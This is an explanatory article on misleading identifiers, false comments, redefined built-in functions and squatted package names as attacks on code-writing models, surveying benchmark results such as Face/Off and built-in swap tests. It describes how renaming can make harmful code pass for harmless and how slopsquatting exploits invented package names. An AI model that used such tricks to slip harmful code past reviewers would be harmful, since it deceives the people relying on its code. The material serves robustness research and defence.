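# Misleading Names and Unexpected API Behaviour as Attacks on Code-Writing Models

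## What is a misleading name, and when does it become an attack?

In programming, a misleading name suggests a behaviour the code does not have. Programmers choose names mostly for other people, because a computer will usually run a program the same way whatever its parts are called. Misleading names have become a security question because language models now read and write code too. A model receives the names along with the rest of the text, so a person who controls the names may be able to influence what the model concludes about the code or writes next.

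### What the machine runs and what people read

An identifier is a name that a programmer chooses for a function, variable, class or module. A function is a series of statements that returns a value to the code that called it. A variable holds a value, a class is a template for making objects, and a module is a file of code that other files can load. A library is a published collection of modules, and its application programming interface (API) is the set of functions and classes it offers to other programs. The behaviour, or semantics, of code is the values it returns and the effects it has when it runs, such as deleting a file.

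Some of the text in a program exists only for readers. In Python, a comment runs from a hash sign to the end of the line, and the Python documentation's *Lexical analysis* states that the syntax ignores it. One exception is a comment in the first two lines that declares the file's character encoding. A docstring is a plain-language description at the top of a function, class or module. Python skips it when executing the code but, according to the documentation's *Glossary*, stores it in an attribute called `__doc__`, where help tools can find it. A false docstring therefore doesn't change a function's results unless a program explicitly reads the docstring.

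Identifiers are harder to classify because they do two jobs. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) distinguish a nominal role from a descriptive one. The nominal role is to connect each use of a variable with its definition, which any distinct label could do. The descriptive role is to give a reader a hint about purpose through the words in the name. Only the nominal role is needed to run the code. CPython, the standard implementation of Python, compiles source code into an internal form called bytecode, which omits comments and refers to each local variable of a function by a numbered slot.

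A code model is a language model that people use to read, explain, complete or write code. Its input is the source text, including the comments and descriptive words that the compiler discards. By itself, it predicts an answer from that text without running anything. A coding agent is a code model that works in a loop with tools. It can search files, edit them and run commands, so it has ways to find out what a function does besides reading its name.

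### One function under three sets of names

This Python function returns the largest number in a list, and its names are accurate:

```python
def find_largest(numbers):
    largest = numbers[0]
    for number in numbers:
        if number > largest: largest = number
    return largest
```

Anonymous renaming replaces the names with neutral placeholders:

```python
def func0(var0):
    var1 = var0[0]
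    for var2 in var0:
        if var2 > var1: var1 = var2
    return var1
```

Misleading renaming puts in meaningful names that point to a different behaviour:

```python
def find_smallest(numbers):
    smallest = numbers[0]
    for number in numbers:
        if number > smallest: smallest = number
    return smallest
```

Given the list `[3, 8, 5]`, all three versions return 8. Each starts by holding 3, replaces it with 8 because 8 is greater, and keeps 8 when it reaches 5. Someone who trusted the name `find_smallest` would expect 3. Only the "greater than" sign in the fourth line contradicts the name.

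For this to work, every use of a name must change along with its definition, and two variables must not end up with the same name. If `number` and `largest` both became `value`, the loop would overwrite the stored number at every step and the function would return 5, the last number in the list.

Programs that differ only by consistent renaming are alpha-equivalent, a term from the lambda calculus, the formal system for describing computation that the mathematician Alonzo Church introduced in the 1930s. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, give a formal definition. Let *x* be a program and *f*(*x*) what happens when it runs. Let *g* be a permutation of the valid identifiers, meaning a rule that exchanges names without ever merging two of them, and let *T*(*g*, *x*) be the program after the exchange. Renaming is harmless when

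*f*(*T*(*g*, *x*)) = *f*(*x*).

Alpha-equivalence is stricter than giving the same answers, which Shen and colleagues call shared functionality. Python's built-in function `max` also returns 8 for this list, but it may use different steps. A consistent renaming also preserves the order of the steps, the flow of data between them, the operations and the constants.

Researchers who study code models favour renaming because a simple comparison of syntax can establish that two programs differ only in their names, whereas no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike. If a model describes a function correctly when it is called `find_largest` but wrongly when it is called `find_smallest`, the name is probably the cause, since nothing else in the code has changed.

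### When renaming changes the program

Renaming preserves a program's semantics only if its behaviour does not depend on the names. Sometimes it does, most simply when a name is also used outside the text being edited. If another file still calls `find_largest` after the definition has been renamed to `func0`, the call fails. Similarly, a snippet can call a library function by a new name only if it first binds that name to the function.

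A function's parameters, the names in brackets after its own name, look local, but code outside the function may depend on them. Python lets a caller write `find_largest(numbers=[3, 8, 5])`, and that call stops working if the parameter is renamed `var0`. Hastings, Galindo Salgado and colleagues (2018), in *PEP 570*, a design document for the Python language, point out that once callers use a parameter's name this way, it is part of the API, and a library author cannot change it without breaking their code. Their proposal, adopted in Python 3.8, lets an author mark parameters that callers can fill only by position, so the author can still rename them.

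The most difficult case is code that looks names up as strings while it runs, which programmers call reflection. For example, a program might contain correct functions called `find_largest` and `find_smallest`, take the word "largest" from a user, attach it to "find_" and call the function with the resulting name. If someone then swaps the two function names throughout the source code, the program still runs without an error, but a user who asks for the largest number gets the smallest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues concede that no method can detect every such case, because a program can compute the string in any way. They accept the risk in their own work because reflection is rarely used with Python's built-in functions.

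Finding code by name at run time is common enough in Android apps to need routine precautions. Android's build optimiser, R8, removes unused code and renames much of the rest. Pai and Weiss (2025), in *Configure and troubleshoot R8 Keep Rules*, explain that R8 works out which code an app uses by following direct calls and cannot predict dynamic access. Android Developers' *Keep rule use cases and examples* adds that libraries often load a class by giving its name as a string, which R8 cannot detect. Developers therefore write "keep rules", which list the classes and functions that R8 must not remove or rename. In their research, Shen and colleagues similarly exclude names that can affect how a program finds things at run time.

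### Four places where a sign can be false

A misleading local name is the mildest case. The name `find_smallest` is wrong, but a reader can work out what the function does from its five lines alone.

A comment or docstring is misleading when it contradicts the code it describes. The line `timeout = 30  # wait ten seconds` sets the timeout to 30, presumably in seconds, despite the comment. Van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan (2001) write in *PEP 8*, the Python style guide: "Comments that contradict the code are worse than no comments."

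A familiar function can also acquire a new behaviour. The conventional semantics of `len` is to return the length of something, and that of `print` is to display it. Python allows a programmer to exchange them:

```python
len, print = print, len
```

If a Python program swaps the built-in names `len` and `print`, `len("hello")` displays the word and `print("hello")` returns 5. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used swaps of this kind to test whether language models notice the change. The example is artificial, though they note that popular libraries do redefine built-in names for legitimate purposes. A redefined built-in is harder to check than a bad local name because the call looks ordinary and the line that changed its meaning may be in another file. Python's wildcard import, which brings in every public name from a module at once, makes the change harder still to trace. PEP 8 advises against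 it because readers and many automated tools can no longer see which names are in use.

Package names are the furthest from the code they describe, because before installation there may be no code on the programmer's machine to compare with the name. Programmers install libraries by name from package registries, which are public stores such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A Python library has one name for installing it and another for loading it into a program. The two usually match, but the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains that PyPI does not enforce this convention. The image library Pillow is a harmless exception. It is installed as `Pillow` but loaded as `PIL`, because it began as a modified copy of an older library called PIL and its developers wanted existing programs to keep working. Someone who sees `import PIL` and assumes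 that the name to install is also `PIL` will be wrong.

### Accident and attack

Many misleading names and comments are not malicious. A programmer may change the code and forget to update the comment, or choose a slightly inaccurate name that cannot be changed later. For example, Python's `co_freevars` attribute should list a function's free variables, meaning every variable the function uses that is not its own. According to the Python documentation, "despite its name" it lists only those that come from an enclosing function. The name has led some programmers to use "free variable" in this narrower sense.

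Familiar symbols can also surprise people without anyone intending harm. In R8's keep rules, an exclamation mark means "not", so a rule to keep `!com.example.my_package.**` looks like an instruction not to keep that package. Pai and Weiss warn that the rule actually makes R8 keep everything in the app outside that package.

A misleading name becomes an attack when someone chooses it because a reader will believe it, and intends to harm the reader or a third party. The intent to harm is necessary because someone can also register a misleading name to protect people. For example, programmers import the library Beautiful Soup as `bs4`, but its official name on PyPI is `beautifulsoup4`. PyPI's *Dummy package for Beautiful Soup* describes how the library's developer also registered `bs4`, so that anyone who typed it by mistake would still get the right library. An attacker would also have wanted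 the name because people type it by mistake.

A program's text often doesn't show whether a misleading name is a mistake or an attack. The five lines of `find_smallest` would be identical in either case. The difference matters for estimating risk because accidental errors occur wherever programmers happen to be careless, mostly in places where little depends on them, while an attacker will put the misleading name on the line that matters. How often a model goes wrong on ordinary, badly named code is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against an attacker.

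What the attacker needs, and what can follow, depends on where the sign is.

| False sign | What the attacker must control | What follows if a reader believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Local name | Code that the reader will inspect, such as a proposed change to a shared project | A wrong explanation, in which harmful code passes for harmless |
| Comment or docstring | The text beside the code; the code can stay as it is | A wrong explanation, or new code that relies on the false description |
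| Familiar function with a new behaviour | Code that takes effect before the victim's code, such as a module it loads | Wrong code, with calls that look correct and do something else |
| Package name | A registry account and a name that nobody else holds | An installed malicious package |

An attack through a package name requires the least access, since the attacker never has to touch the victim's project. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* describes PyPI as open to all Python developers, and the only requirement it gives for a project's name is that it be unique there. PyPI describes itself as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them", although its staff and outside researchers try to find and remove malicious packages. Typosquatters register names close to those of popular packages and wait for someone to make a typing error. In slopsquatting,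 a newer variant, the attacker registers a name that code models tend to invent.

A bad package can do harm even before any program loads it, because some packages need a build step on the user's machine, and that step can run the package's code. A wrong explanation does no harm until somebody acts on it, for instance by approving the change it describes. A chatbot's user may catch the mistake first, but a coding agent with permission to edit files and install packages can run a command based on its own misreading without a person stepping in.

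## How much do models misread code when its names mislead?

Researchers were fooling code models by renaming variables years before chatbots could program. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) attacked code2vec, a neural network that reads a function and predicts a suitable name for it. Given a Java function that sorts a list, code2vec predicted `sort` with 98.54% confidence. When they renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes`, the prediction changed to `contains`, with 99.97% confidence, even though the function still sorted the list.

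Yefet and colleagues calculated how a different variable name would push a neural network toward the wrong answer they wanted, much as training calculates how a small change to each of a network's internal weights would change its error. They left the weights unchanged, tried the most promising name, and repeated the process until the answer changed. On three types of network, this produced the chosen wrong answer in up to 89% of attempts and some wrong answer in up to 94%. In a C# example, renaming a variable to the meaningless string `scsqbhj` caused a network to fill a gap in a different function with the wrong field. The code still compiled, so the result was a real bug.

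Neither `ttypes` nor `scsqbhj` would suggest the wrong answer to a programmer. The names exploited quirks of one network, and the attacker needed that network, or an imitation of it, to find such names. The problem looked much like adversarial images, where tiny pixel changes fool an image classifier, and it seemed that training could fix it. Yefet and colleagues found that some defences greatly reduced the attack's success with a 2% relative loss of accuracy.

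Later attacks used more natural names. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) introduced ALERT, which picks substitute names that look plausible to human judges and needs no access to the model's internals. Against CodeBERT, an early language model for code, it succeeded 54% of the time on predicting vulnerabilities, 28% on detecting whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and 36% on identifying a program's author. Training CodeBERT further on such examples made it 88% more robust to ALERT. The attack may have been weaker than these results suggest, since *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) measured an average success rate of only 20% over three tasks. The ReCode benchmark (2022) extended this kind of testing to models that generate code, changing docstrings as well as code.

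In *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced the names in large collections of code without targeting any particular model. The new names were either random strings or names shuffled from elsewhere, so that `bubble_sort` might become `aes_encryption`. One task was code search, in which a model ranks the function that fits a description against 999 others. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer, so 100% means that the right answer always came first. For Java, replacing all the names cut the score from 70% to 17%, with almost no difference between random and shuffled names. However, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on each renamed collection, so each model could learn that its names were worthless. The experiment therefore measures how much information names carry,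 but doesn't show what happens when a model that has learned to rely on names meets false ones.

Later work has mostly tested general-purpose, instruction-following models, using names that were not optimised against them. Ordinary names taken from the wrong program were enough to mislead these models.

### Face/Off: the same code under four sets of names

The most direct measurement is Face/Off, the experiment that Shen and colleagues published in September 2026. The four large models it tested, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, date from 2023 and 2024, and some of the smaller ones are older. The results are good evidence about how false names affect a language model, but a poor estimate of how often they would fool a current one.

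Each program appears with four sets of names: the originals, "perturbative" names with similar meanings, anonymous names that serve as neutral placeholders, and misleading names, which Shen and colleagues call "confusing". The misleading names come from an unrelated donor program. Each one replaces a name of the same kind, such as a function or parameter name, in order of appearance. Shen and colleagues didn't check that the donor's names were wrong for the new program, so one will occasionally fit.

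To isolate the effect of names, Shen and colleagues checked that the versions of a program had identical syntax apart from the names, and they did not rename outside library functions. Three of the four tasks use the same 600 functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source code with its documentation. For 2 of the 600, the description mentioned the function by name, so they updated it to avoid revealing the renaming.

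In the matching task, the model sees a function and a description and says whether they match. In the completion task, it sees the start of a function and writes the rest, which must pass hidden tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for matching and Pass@1 for completion.

| Task and model | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
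| Matching, Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Matching, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Matching, GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Completion, GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Completion, Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| Completion, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| Completion, GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

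In matching, guessing would score 50%. Most of the fall came from models rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 57% of them under the original names and 15% under misleading ones. Llama 3 also began to accept descriptions of unrelated code, which it did 18% of the time. (The paper gives GPT-3.5-turbo's score with anonymous names as 67.6% in one place and about 71.5% in two others. Both are well above its score with misleading names.)

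Misleading names hurt code search more. They lowered mean reciprocal rank from 93% to 37% for CodeBERT and from 91% to 47% for OpenAI's commercial model text-embedding-3. With anonymous names, both models scored about 72%.

The results for summaries are harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues scored one-sentence summaries with ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a summary shares, in order, with a human-written description. Misleading names lowered the four large models' scores from between 17.8 and 19.9 to between 12.8 and 14.6. But in a side experiment, the researchers put all of a program's words and symbols in random order, and GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries still scored 15.0, higher than the 12.8 the model got for intact code with misleading names. Evidently a model can score fairly well by using a program's vocabulary, even without identifying what the program does.

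Completion is the most convincing of the four tasks because tests check the result. Misleading names cut Pass@1 by 11 to 29 percentage points, or 17 to 34 per cent of the original score. Replacing the meaningful name with `func0` did much less harm. Three models lost 2 to 6 per cent of their original score, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 improved slightly. This suggests the test was mostly fair, even though Shen and colleagues had removed the description of each problem, which may have left the function's name as the only statement of what the code was for. The opening lines must usually have contained enough information to complete the code, and the models went wrong when a false name conflicted with that information.

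In one example, the original function computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, the average distance of its numbers from their mean. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it correctly with both the original and the anonymous names. But when the function was called `even_odd_count`, the model ignored the averaging in the line it had been given and wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference.

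All four models also completed code better with anonymous names than with similar ones. A nearly right name may do more harm than an anonymous one, perhaps because it has associations of its own, though Shen and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis.

### Losing a hint or following a false one

Misleading renaming removes a useful hint and adds a false one, so a lower score doesn't show which of the two made a model fail. To separate these effects, Shen and colleagues gave each model a program and asked it to choose between two descriptions, one of that program and one of the donor program that had supplied the misleading names. A model that had only lost a hint should do about as well with misleading names as with anonymous ones, while a model that followed the names should choose the donor's description more often.

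| Model | Original | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

The three stronger models did almost as well without the hint, so they could tell from the code alone which description was right. With misleading names, however, they chose the donor's description in 21 to 27 per cent of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo did little better than chance. None of the models relied only on the names, since a model that did would have been wrong nearly every time.

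The test makes the false answer about as tempting as it can be, because the donor's description shares words with the donor's names. But an attacker who proposes harmful code under innocent names could also write an innocent description to match.

The summaries also moved toward the donor's description, resembling it more than a random program's, but they still resembled the correct description most. When Shen and colleagues changed only one name per program, changing the function's name lowered summary scores more than changing a parameter or a local variable, even though the function's name appears only about once in the code and the others appear two or three times. An attacker may therefore need to change only the function's name.

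Names from outside the snippet also have some influence. Shen and colleagues gave library functions neutral local names at the top of the code and used those names from then on. Matching accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower than in a control with a similar inserted block of code that did nothing. The control was necessary because the useless block alone lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy by 14 points.

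### When the answer is in plain sight

Shen and colleagues also looked for a task in which names should not matter. From 217 Python projects, they chose 317 variables whose type, such as integer or list, was clear from the nearby code. For example, if a program sets a variable to `[]`, the variable holds a list whatever its name suggests. They removed comments and type labels that would have revealed the type, then gave each variable either a placeholder name or a real name that suggested a conflicting type.

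Misleading names had little effect on the models' scores. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 90.5% with the original names and 89.0% with misleading ones, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.2% and 87.4%. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with misleading names. None of these differences was statistically significant.

This suggests that models rely on names when the answer is hard to work out from the code. But the control was also easier in other ways. Shen and colleagues changed only one name in each snippet and left the others accurate, whereas the main experiment replaced all the eligible names at once. Most of the variables also had simple types. A harmful function that an attacker has spread over many lines will be more like the main tasks than this control.

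### Attempts to correct the bias

In the summary task, Shen and colleagues showed the models examples of renamed code with correct answers. They also told the models that the names might have been altered and instructed them to replace the names with placeholders before answering. Scores on misleading code improved in several cases and scores on ordinary code barely changed, but no combination of these methods closed the gap between the two. The lack of a warning therefore doesn't fully explain why models follow false names.

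They then retrained three smaller models. Training CodeBERT on code with anonymous names raised its summary score on misleading code from 9.8 to 13.8 but lowered its score on ordinary code from 19.5 to 18.5. CodeT5 and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B showed the same trade-off. Training on an equal mixture of ordinary and anonymous code preserved most of the ordinary performance but lost most of the improvement on misleading names. One would expect this if names are usually informative, because a model that learns to disregard them loses useful information about ordinary code.

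*Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) presents CodeSteer, a method that doesn't require retraining the model. CodeSteer first analyses a program to find the lines that affect its output. While the model answers, it then increases the attention, or weight, that those lines receive in the model's calculations. On code disguised by renaming and three other kinds of rewriting, this often restored small open models to roughly their accuracy on the original. CodeSteer requires access to the model's internals, so customers of closed commercial models can't use it.

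### Predicting what the code returns

Describing or summarising code partly means saying what it is for, and sometimes only the names contain that information. Predicting a program's output is a stricter test, because the output depends on the operations alone. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of task to test somewhat newer models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3-Coder 480B and Llama 4 Maverick.

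Le and colleagues had models summarise Python classes from a benchmark called ClassEval and solutions to programming competitions from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o graded the results against reference summaries. Disguising the names lowered GPT-4o's own score for summarising whole classes from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, while the score of the least affected model, DeepSeek V3, fell from 87.7 to 76.7. On the competition solutions, the changes ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7. Disguising the names removed little information from those programs because their variable names were typically about two characters long, compared with eight in ClassEval.

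One of the classes implements the game Minesweeper. When the class had its original names, GPT-4o recognised the game and explained how a player wins. Without them, it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid, which is a worse summary but not a false one. Much of the fall in these scores comes from losing a hint, so it is little evidence of deception.

For output prediction, Le and colleagues selected 37 classes and 96 competition solutions with many branches and loops, and told the models to simulate each program step by step. They renamed the code in four ways: with placeholders, with strings of nearly identical characters that are hard to tell apart, with terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, and with names that imply the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up. Averaged over the four models, Pass@1 fell by these amounts:

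| New names | Fall on ClassEval | Fall on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | 4 points | 7 points |
| Hard to tell apart | 9 points | 14 points |
| From another field | 2 points | 9 points |
| Misleading | 4 points | 3 points |

Misleading names hurt performance somewhat, but names that were hard to tell apart hurt it far more, even though they don't suggest anything false. When a model has to trace a program step by step, losing track of which variable is which seems to be a bigger danger than believing a misleading name. The samples are small, and each ClassEval class is worth 2.7 points, so minor differences in the table may be due to chance.

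Renaming may lower scores partly because models can no longer recall a memorised answer and have to work the problem out, rather than because they understand the code less well. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model still gave the answer that had been right for the old ones. On the competition problems, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names and twice with misleading ones, while Llama 4 Maverick did so nine times and three times. The familiar names had apparently helped the models recall published answers.

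Small models seem easier to mislead on this task. In Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model predicted 64% of outputs correctly when names were uninformative and 52% when they were misleading. Human programmers' overall score hardly changed.

### Repairing bugs

A misreading matters more when the model goes on to edit the code. In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi and Yang (2026) tested five models that other researchers had trained to fix bugs in short Java functions. They gave one identifier in each program a different but natural name, such as changing `temp` to `count`, and let each model propose ten repairs. They measured Pass@10, the share of bugs for which at least one of the ten repairs passed the tests.

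Renaming a single local variable cut Pass@10 by 50 to 57 per cent relative to the original. Renaming the method cut it by only 3 to 8 per cent, and renaming a parameter changed it by less than 6 per cent in either direction. The large drop for local variables is more surprising because Rabbi and Yang excluded programs in which the renaming changed the faulty line.

With 100 bugs, Pass@10 should be a whole-number percentage, but the published scores for local variables include 14.53% and 6.54%. All ten scores fit the formula n/(100 + n), where n is the number of repaired bugs. If Rabbi and Yang calculated them that way, the models repaired between 17 and 33 of the 100 bugs before the renaming and between 7 and 14 after it. The relative fall would then be slightly larger than the one they report.

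Nobody has explained why local variables matter so much more than parameters, which play a similar part in a short function. Rabbi and Yang suggest that the models relied on naming patterns from their training. The models, versions of PLBART and CodeT5, are small and old, and the new names were not meant to mislead. The experiment shows that a harmless change of name can make a specialised repair model fail, but we can't tell from it whether a current model would fail too.

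Small average effects can also hide many changes in individual answers. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small models that write checks for hardware designs. Neutral renaming lowered one model's accuracy by 1 point and raised the other's by almost 10, yet 10% and 20% of their previously correct answers became wrong. Adding redundant brackets made even more of them wrong, 22% and 27%. Some apparent sensitivity to names is therefore sensitivity to any change in the text.

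### What is known about newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun Face/Off on the models of 2026. The closest equivalent is *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026), which tested how well models from late 2025 predict the output of short Python functions. It replaced the names in the functions with randomly chosen common names from 50 large Python projects, so the new names were meaningful but irrelevant. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy barely changed, from 99.2% to 98.4%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99.2% to 75.8%.

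GPT-5.2's drop from 99% should not be attributed to the names. Its score also fell to 76.4% when Spiess and colleagues kept the names and rewrote the syntax, and to 79.6% when they kept the code and changed the inputs. It scored 76.2% on the original code and inputs when the prompt told it to track types and errors. Almost any change to the published benchmark had the same effect, so the 99% is the unusual result.

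Scores can also fall after renaming because of how answers are graded. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 to write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave. When they replaced the names in the task with random strings, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 18% for Claude and from 9% to 7% for GPT-5. But the automatic grader required certain names that the task often didn't mention. A model could guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK`, but not its random replacement, `Octvcq`. When they graded the same answers by behaviour, the fall shrank to about 3 points for Claude and disappeared for GPT-5.

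These results suggest that the strongest models can cope with names that are merely unhelpful. Broader tests, which rewrite code in several ways without changing what it does, have had mixed results. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) found that such rewrites barely affected GPT-5.4 when it judged whether an edit preserved a program's behaviour. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that artificial rewrites cut the success rate of an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol from 63.3% to 49.7%.

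Evidence about names that point the wrong way is thinner and comes from individual cases. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found one by searching through a model's answers for unexpected errors. A user's script contained this JavaScript function:

```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
    return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so `randomNum(10, 2)` picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, giving a result from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B, a model from 2025, wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Other names that suggest a range, such as `upper` and `lower`, also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset`, which describe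 what the parameters do, prevented it.

The function is one line long and its arithmetic is easy, so the type-inference result doesn't mean that short code is safe. Karvonen and colleagues ran the model without a separate reasoning stage, which may have made the shortcut more likely. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, which caught most of the false names in readable code but repeated them after the code had been obfuscated.

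## Do models notice when a familiar function or operator has a new meaning?

Programmers and models interpret a built-in function such as `len` from memory. They are nearly always right, because people rarely change what `len` does. Researchers have changed such functions on purpose to test whether a model follows the definition it is given or the meaning it learned in training.

### Swapping two built-in functions

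The best-known test is from 2023. Miceli-Barone and colleagues exchanged pairs of Python's built-in names and asked for the rest of a function, as in this prompt:

```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

The correct body is `len(print(x))` because, after the swap, the inner call returns the length of `x` and the outer call displays it. The familiar `print(len(x))` now crashes because its inner call displays `x` and returns Python's empty value, `None`, which has no length for the outer call to return.

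Miceli-Barone and colleagues built 1,000 problems of this kind from 559 Python repositories on GitHub, each with at least 100 stars. They randomly picked functions that had a docstring and used at least two built-ins, then added a line above each function to swap two of the built-ins it used. The swap made the original function body wrong, so they created a correct version by exchanging the two names in the body. They then calculated the probability a model assigned to each version, given the swap line, the function's opening line and its docstring.

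The test covered about 30 models from OpenAI, Meta, Salesforce and Google, all of them completion models, which continue a text instead of answering questions. Every model rated the wrong function body as more probable every time and so scored zero, where guessing would score 50%.

Larger models were often worse. In Meta's OPT family and OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the preference for the wrong body grew with size, and the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, did worse than plain GPT-3. Salesforce's CodeGen models, which specialise in code, changed little with size, and the versions with extra Python training did worse. OpenAI's Codex models seemed to improve with size, but there were only two of them. Google's FLAN-T5 models showed no clear trend.

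Larger models are usually better at predicting ordinary Python, where `print(len(x))` is the expected continuation. The original functions also came from popular public repositories, so some models may have seen them in training, which would have further favoured the wrong body. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues swapped functions that were less standard, from the repositories themselves or from outside libraries, the GPT-3 models still preferred the wrong body, but less strongly, which is consistent with the error coming from familiarity.

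Chat models did slightly better on a different version of the test, in which they saw both programs, in both orders, and had to say which was more likely to be correct. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 chose the right one less than 4% of the time, and two early Claude models from Anthropic did so 10 to 18% of the time. The prompt demanded only the number of the program, so the models could not work through the swap in writing before answering. ChatGPT and GPT-4 still failed in a few longer conversations where the researchers gave them hints.

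No one seems to have published a rerun of this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Its scores date from early 2023 and shouldn't be used as an estimate for current models.

### Counting from one

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a rule of the language instead of a name. Python counts list positions from 0, so `["a", "b", "c"][1]` is "b". The researchers told GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 to use "ThonPy", an invented language that is identical to Python except that it counts from 1, so the same expression gives "a". The models had to predict what programs would return and write new ones.

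A model could fail this test because it had missed the instruction, so Wu and colleagues also asked for simple list lookups, which any model that had understood the new rule should get right. ThonPy was one of 11 tasks with altered rules, alongside arithmetic in base 9 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. On most of them, the models did better than chance but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual rules. ThonPy's rule isn't exotic, since the programming languages MATLAB and R also count from 1.

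### Old symbols with new meanings, and wholly new symbols

A model may do badly under altered rules because the old meaning interferes or because any new rule is hard to apply. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark that helps separate these causes.

Its programs are in C\*, a small language resembling C, with whole-number variables, arithmetic, conditions and loops. The prompt contains the language's grammar and a complete set of formal rules for running programs in it. Under one rule, for example, a plus sign between two numbers gives their sum. Thimmaiah and colleagues changed the rules in two ways. In the "swapped" version, familiar operators trade meanings: `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `<=` with `>=`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or". In the "new symbols" version, the operators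 and keywords become letters of the Caucasian Albanian script, which a model will rarely have seen, and the rules define what each one does.

Take this short program, in simplified C\*:

```c
int a;
int b;
a = 6;
b = a + 2;
if (b > a) { b = b * 2; } else { b = 0; }
```

Under the standard rules, `b` becomes 8, which is greater than 6, so the program doubles it to 16. Under the swapped rules, `a + 2` means 6 minus 2, so `b` becomes 4. The condition `b > a` now means 4 is less than 6, which is true, and `b * 2` means 4 divided by 2, so `b` ends as 2. A model that applies the new meaning of `+` but the usual meaning of `>` will take the other branch and answer 0.

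In the first of the benchmark's three tasks, a model predicts the final value of every variable, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight tested set-ups on 162 short programs adapted from human-written code. The researchers had replaced meaningful variable names with random strings so that the names could not help or mislead the models. They wrote the rules in two notations, "small-step", in which each rule describes one tiny operation, and that of the K framework, in which rules cover larger steps.

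| Model | K: standard | K: swapped | K: new symbols | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 88 | 2 | 58 | 89 | 2 | 59 |
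| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| GPT-4o mini, step by step | 78 | 2 | 38 | 65 | 3 | 27 |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy of up to 90% under standard rules and drops of as much as 40 to 60 points. Some individual results are more extreme, with DeepSeek-Qwen 32B falling from 95% to 3%.

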